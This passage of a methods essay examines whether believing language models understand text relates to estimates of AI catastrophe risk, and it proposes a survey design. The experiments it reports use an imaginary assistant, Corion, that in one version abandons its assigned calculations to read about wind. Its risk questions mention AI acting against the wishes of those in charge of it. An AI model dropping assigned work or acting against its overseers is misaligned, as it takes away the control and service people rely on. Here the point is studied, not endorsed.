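Descriptions had clearer effects on perceived harm when they gave people different facts. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 2,702 people in total, about an imaginary office assistant called Corion. In every version, Corion does calculations, solves problems and summarises information.

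The first experiment varied whether Corion was autonomous. Half of the 254 participants read that it acts completely independently and can turn itself on. In their version, after a cool breeze, it decided to stop doing calculations and read about wind instead. The others read that it never acts independently and stayed off until someone turned it on. The second experiment, with 256 people, varied whether Corion was sentient. It enjoyed the breeze in one version and had no senses, moods or emotions in the other.

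Participants then rated whether AI in general is harmful, for example to future generations, on a seven-point scale. Describing Corion as autonomous raised these ratings by about 0.5 points (0.28 standard deviations), and describing it as sentient raised them by about the same amount (0.32 standard deviations). With an effect of 0.28, a randomly chosen reader of the autonomous version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

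Combining all four experiments, Pauketat and colleagues found that autonomy raised perceived threat more than sentience did, and that the effect of sentience on threat was inconsistent. This fits the surveys by Field and by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which beliefs about AI's goals and whether it can be controlled were associated with concern about catastrophe. The experiments also show that telling people an AI sets its own goals can make them see AI as more harmful, which the surveys could not show.

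The experiments can't fully separate sentience from autonomy. People who read that Corion was sentient also rated it about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale of autonomy, although the description of its feelings did not mention independence. They may have found sentient AI threatening partly because they assumed it would also act independently.

It is also impossible to tell which description changed people's views, because every participant in the first two experiments read either a strong claim of autonomy or a strong denial of it, and no group read a neutral description. The denial may have reassured people, the claim may have alarmed them, or both. The denial is itself a deflationary description, so its effect is the one needed to interpret a survey of people who call language models mere tools, but the difference between the two groups doesn't isolate that effect.

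Describing an AI as sentient raised support for bans on advanced AI by about 0.3 standard deviations, but describing it as autonomous had no significant effect. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which describing a robot as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research. The results may differ because of the questions asked. Pauketat and colleagues' scale included bans on things such as "AI-enhanced humans", which someone alarmed by an office assistant that chooses its own tasks has no particular reason to support.

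### Why the results differ

Hou and colleagues found almost no effect of human-like language, while Pauketat and colleagues found that a human-like system seemed more threatening. The two results are compatible if people respond to what they learn about a system and pay little attention to whether the verbs are human-like. Readers learned that the independent version of Corion could ignore its assigned work. They rated its autonomy at 75 on a 100-point scale and the other version's at 12, so the description changed how they saw the system. Readers of the plain and human-like articles on language models learned mostly the same facts.

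Sample size also matters. Hou and colleagues' result for language models is about 0.17 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.38, which includes effects as large as those for Corion. Only their combined result, with its upper limit near 0.18, is clearly smaller than the Corion effects. This comparison is rough because the two teams asked different questions, and because most of Hou and colleagues' participants had used chatbots and already had opinions about them, which they could not have had about an imaginary assistant.

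Other experiments on the content of messages had similar results. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* found that Americans who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than those who read a text presenting it as a Pandora's box. Pictures made no difference, even when they showed menacing AIs from films. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's environmental effects, and the positive version lowered support for regulation. Neither experiment was about understanding, and these findings concern support for AI or its regulation, not estimates of its risk.

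Arguments about danger do not always raise risk estimates, however. Kestin and Soares surveyed a Harvard audience that gave higher estimates after the talk, though the survey had no comparison group. The essays that Field assigned to AI experts had no detectable effect.

### The experiment that would test a deflationary description

None of these experiments tested whether people give a different probability of catastrophe after reading that language models understand text than after reading that the models predict text without understanding it. Such a study would also need to ask participants whether they think the models understand text, to check that the readings had changed their minds. It would need a control group that read about something else, to show which of the two descriptions had the effect.

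Even a successful experiment would produce a small difference between the groups. Suppose the deflationary text reduced the share of readers who credit the models with understanding from 50% to 30%, and each person who changed their mind lowered their estimate of extinction risk by 5 percentage points. The average for the whole group would fall by 0.2 × 5, or 1 point. In the 2023 AI researcher survey, estimates had a standard deviation of 23 points. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 8,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

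Asking people for the same probability before and after the reading would reduce the sample needed, because answers vary more between people than within them. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.9, about 1,700 people in each group would be enough. However, people may repeat their first answer to look consistent, which would hide part of the effect.

The text could also change readers' risk estimates in other ways. A reader told that a model understands nothing may conclude that it is incompetent, or that the company selling it is dishonest. To isolate the effect of beliefs about understanding, the researchers would have to describe the same abilities in both texts, as the stories about Corion did.

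## What could create, hide or distort a link

Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence has to come from surveys that ask the same people about both understanding and risk. The correlation in such a survey can come out too strong, too weak or with the wrong sign, even if everyone answers honestly.

### Third factors

A third factor that affects both beliefs can make them correlate even if neither influences the other. The correlation it adds is the product of its correlations with the two answers, as in the earlier calculations for gender and safety researchers. To produce a correlation of 0.2 on its own, a factor would need to correlate at about 0.45 with both answers.

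Personal characteristics seem to have too little influence to create or hide a link between views of language model understanding and estimates of AI risk. None of those that Michael and colleagues tested in the 2022 NLP survey could have shifted the correlation between the two beliefs by more than about 0.04. Their relationship to views of risk can also change direction between surveys. Women in that survey were more likely to call a catastrophe plausible, but Grace and colleagues report that women tended to expect less extreme outcomes from AI, whether good or bad.

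Region may matter more in a worldwide sample. In the 2023 AI researcher survey, people who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task about 11 years earlier than other respondents. Their median estimate of extinction risk was 10%, compared with 5% for people who had studied in Europe or North America. Pooling the regions would produce a positive correlation between expecting faster progress and giving a higher estimate of extinction risk, even if the two were unrelated within each region.

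Familiarity with safety arguments probably also makes the link look more positive than it is. In the same survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was 9% among people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought little. The link would be inflated if reading about AI safety also raises people's opinion of the models. Grace and colleagues point out that concern may instead lead people to think about the subject more.

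Differences between subfields could strengthen or weaken a positive link. The safety researchers in Field's survey had more confidence in existing methods than academics did and were also more worried, which strengthens the link. Researchers who study how AI systems fail in hospitals or courts might have a low opinion of the models and worry a great deal, which would weaken it.

### Why controlling for expected progress can mislead

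Expected progress is a much stronger candidate than any of these. In the 2022 NLP survey, it had a correlation of 0.42 with crediting models with understanding. Experts also differ widely about how much progress to expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a likelihood of 81%, and another quarter gave 30%.

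Researchers often control for a third factor, which means comparing only people who are alike in that respect. In the invented example below, 100 people credit language models with understanding and 100 doubt it. The cells show how many of them call a catastrophe plausible.

| | Expect AGI this century | Do not expect it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediters | 40 of 80 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
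| Doubters | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Overall, people who credit language models with understanding are 16 percentage points more likely to call a catastrophe plausible, a correlation of about 0.17. The gap is zero among people with the same expectation about AGI, so an analyst who controlled for that expectation would report no link.

Whether the analyst would be right depends on which belief came first. Suppose rapid progress led some people to conclude both that AGI was near and that the models must understand something. Their views on understanding then didn't affect their risk estimates, and controlling for expected progress correctly removes the 16 points. But suppose people first decided that the models understand nothing, so they stopped expecting AGI and worried less. Expected progress is then a mediator, a factor on the path from cause to effect, and controlling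 for it removes the 16 points even though they are the effect in question. Both explanations produce the same table, so the answers alone can't show which is true.

Controlling for a mediator can even reverse a link. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the example of a teacher whose quizzes improve grades by making students study longer. Students who love maths also study longer and get better grades. Among students who studied equally long, those without quizzes probably had some other reason to study, such as loving maths, so quizzes look harmful once the analyst controls for hours of study. The same could happen here. Someone who doubts that the models understand anything but still expects AGI soon may expect dramatic change of every kind, including disaster. Controlling for expected progress would then make doubters look more worried than people who think the models understand.

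*Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification*, a paper in a psychology methods journal, warns that a badly chosen control can make an estimate more biased than it would be with no control. Gender and the country someone grew up in are fairly safe choices, since an opinion about chatbots can't change either. Familiarity with safety arguments is a doubtful choice, because being impressed by a model might have led someone to read them.

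Expected progress is also hard to measure. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would outperform humans at every task and others when machines could take over every occupation. These are nearly the same event, but the group forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. If an analyst controls for a measure this unstable, an unknown amount of the influence of expected progress will remain in the result.

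### Vague words and noisy answers

When answers are partly noise, a correlation between them shrinks towards zero. Statisticians call this attenuation. The reliability of a question is the share of the differences between people's answers that reflects real differences between the people, rather than a misreading or a hesitation between two boxes. If the errors in the two answers are unrelated:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

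If the true correlation between crediting models with understanding and estimated risk were 0.30, and the two questions had reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.16 (0.30 × √(0.6 × 0.5)). These reliabilities are guesses, but they seem reasonable for single questions that leave "understand" undefined or ask what is "plausible".

The limit of 0.28 on the missing correlation in the 2022 NLP survey applies to the answers people recorded. By the same formula, with the same two reliabilities, the correlation between the beliefs themselves could be as high as 0.28 / √0.30, or about 0.51.

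Researchers can estimate a question's reliability by asking the same people twice, a few weeks apart, and correlating their answers. Kestin and Soares asked people the same question twice, but only about an hour apart and with a talk on the subject in between, so their results can't be used to estimate reliability.

Asking people the same question again would not reveal every problem with vague words. Someone who takes "understand" to mean "have feelings" will probably take it that way next month too, and give the same answer. The question would look reliable even though it measured beliefs about consciousness in one person and beliefs about competence in another. This would usually weaken the measured link with risk estimates.

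Vague wording can also strengthen a link. The 2022 items stated that some model "could" understand language and that a catastrophe is "plausible". Respondents who interpret such words loosely would be more likely than strict readers to agree with both statements. This would create a positive correlation even if respondents had never connected the two subjects. Asking for a probability, or wording some statements so that agreement expresses doubt, can reduce the problem.

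### Answering as a member of a camp

Field writes that online debate about AI risk has begun to turn "tribal", with people calling each other names such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". A respondent who identifies with one side may answer a question by recalling what that side thinks. If enough people do this, beliefs will seem more closely connected than they logically are.

Allegiance to a camp can distort the link in either direction, depending on which views each camp combines. If one camp thinks that AI is overhyped, that the models understand nothing and that talk of extinction is marketing, while the other thinks AI is powerful and frightening, allegiance inflates a positive link. If the main divide is instead between critics of the AI industry, who call the models stupid and dangerous, and enthusiasts, who call them clever and harmless, allegiance produces a negative link.

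In the 2022 NLP survey, people who thought that a model trained on images and other data as well as text could understand language were less likely to call the carbon footprint of training a major concern (a correlation of −0.28). This may reflect group allegiance, since the emissions from training a model don't depend on whether it understands anything. Alternatively, people who are impressed by the models may think their value justifies the electricity use. But about three quarters of the respondents followed or posted research content on Twitter, where they would have seen these opinions expressed together.

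Loyalty to a camp would also make answers more consistent over time, so high reliability doesn't prove that people considered the question. A better check is to include a few items that divide the camps but have no bearing on risk. If the belief that language models understand predicts those answers as well as it predicts risk estimates, loyalty is a likely reason for both links.

### Who replies

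Non-response bias can create a link or hide one. In a hypothetical population of 400 researchers, half credit language models with understanding and half doubt it, and half of each side worry about catastrophe, so the two beliefs are unrelated. The table shows what a survey would find if one of the four resulting groups replied at a rate of 5% and the other three at 10%.

| Group that replies at half the rate | Crediters who are worried | Doubters who are worried | Correlation in the survey |
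|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Unworried doubters | 50% | 67% | −0.17 |
| Worried doubters | 50% | 33% | +0.17 |

A survey could easily miss people who doubt that language models understand, whether or not they worry about AI risk. Those who don't worry may think the subject silly and delete the invitation. Those who do may distrust the organisers, or publish at conferences that the organisers did not include.

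Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who had replied with 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee, women 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Analysts can correct for gaps like these by giving more weight to the groups that replied less, but only when the characteristic is publicly known. They can't look up what people who never replied think about language models. Field tried to limit the problem by reporting results separately for academics, industry researchers and safety researchers, but there may also be self-selection within each group.

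Self-selection may have hidden a link in the Harvard audience. Before the talk, how much people had read about AI risk did not correlate significantly with their risk estimates, although people more familiar with the subject were more worried in the surveys by Field and by Grace and colleagues. Perhaps people who knew little about the subject came only if they were already worried. Kestin and Soares surveyed only 89 people, so they could also have missed a weak correlation.

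### Skewed probabilities and small ones

A few very high risk estimates can make the ordinary correlation unstable, because it is calculated from the numbers themselves rather than their ranks. Suppose ten people, ordered from the lowest to the highest opinion of what the models understand, put the risk at 4, 6, 2, 8, 7, 1, 9, 3, 5 and 10%. The ordinary correlation and the rank correlation are both 0.30. If the last person answered 90% instead of 10%, the ordinary correlation would rise to 0.52 and the rank correlation would not change. If the first person answered 90% instead of 4%, the ordinary correlation would fall to −0.50 and the rank correlation to −0.08. Rank methods are therefore the better choice, though one person in ten can still change their results.

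The form Kestin and Soares used had a single box for any probability under 5%, and about 42% of researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below that. Ranking the answers can't recover differences within that box, such as between 0.1% and 4%, and doubts about whether models understand may have most of their effect there.

Letting people type any number solves this but creates another problem. A study cited by Grace and colleagues found that people give lower estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events, and some respondents already know such odds. A practised forecaster may write 0.1% where an equally worried colleague writes 2% to mean "hardly any chance". If forecasters as a group also think better or worse of the models than others do, their habits with numbers become a third factor that can distort the link.

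### How many people a survey needs

A survey has 80% power if it would detect a real correlation of a given size four times in five. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed is approximately:

n = (2.80 / arctanh(*r*))² + 3

Here *r* is the correlation to detect and arctanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which barely changes small values. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes 783 people under this formula, compared with 194 for 0.2 and 85 for 0.3. Rank correlations take about 6% more people.

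By this calculation, the 327 people in the 2022 NLP survey were enough to detect a correlation of about 0.15, and Field's 111 were enough for about 0.26. A team that expects a true correlation of 0.30 might recruit 85 people, but if unreliable questions reduce the observed correlation to 0.16, the team needs about 290. Only people who answer both questions count towards these totals, so a survey that assigns questions at random to save time may need several times as many respondents.

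### A questionnaire that would measure the link

A suitable questionnaire would ask about each deflationary claim separately. Respondents would rate the first six statements on a seven-point scale, with separate boxes for "I don't know" and "the statement is unclear to me".

| Belief | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Competence today | The best current language models can work out what a text implies about unfamiliar situations as well as an educated adult can. |
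| Grasp of meaning today | The best current language models know what the words they use refer to. |
| Grasp of meaning in future | Models built in the same way, with more data and computing power, will eventually know what their words refer to. |
| Path to AGI | Scaling up current methods will produce AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. |
| Goals | By 2050, at least one AI system will pursue goals that nobody gave it. |
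| Consciousness | The best current language models have feelings, such as pleasure or pain. |
| Expected progress | In what year will AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work become more likely than not? |

The risk questions would define the outcome as the death of at least 10% of the people alive, before the end of 2100. Respondents would give separate probabilities that AI causes this by acting against the wishes of the people in charge of it, that people cause it by deliberately misusing AI, and that it results from an error by AI in a critical role. They could type a percentage or odds such as "1 in 5,000", and the form would display both to help them catch mistakes. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, would first see the odds of some familiar rare events, to test whether the link depends on the format.

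Another random half would answer the risk questions before the statements. People who have just said that the models understand nothing may lower their risk estimate to look consistent, and comparing the two orders would show whether this happens. Respondents would also report their gender, country, subfield and familiarity with safety arguments. A couple of items, such as the one on carbon footprint, would check for allegiance.

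About 200 respondents would answer everything again three or four weeks later. If a question's estimated reliability were 0.6, the 95% interval would be about 0.50 to 0.68, precise enough for a rough correction for attenuation.

The survey should aim for at least 800 complete responses. AI Impacts got a 15% response rate in 2023 by paying people, and at that rate the survey would need about 5,300 invitations. If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, 800 responses would be enough to detect a true correlation of about 0.18.

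Before collecting any answers, the team should publish its analysis plan, as Grace and colleagues did for their survey. Six statements and three risks make 18 correlations, and about one would be expected to reach significance even if none were real. The plan should therefore name a single main result, such as the rank correlation between agreement that language models "know what the words they use refer to" and the estimated risk of AI acting against people's wishes. The main analysis should not control for expected progress, but a second one can, and the difference between the two will suggest how much of the link could run through expectations about AGI.

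Finally, the team should publish the correlation between every pair of answers, including weak ones like those missing from the 2022 NLP survey's table.
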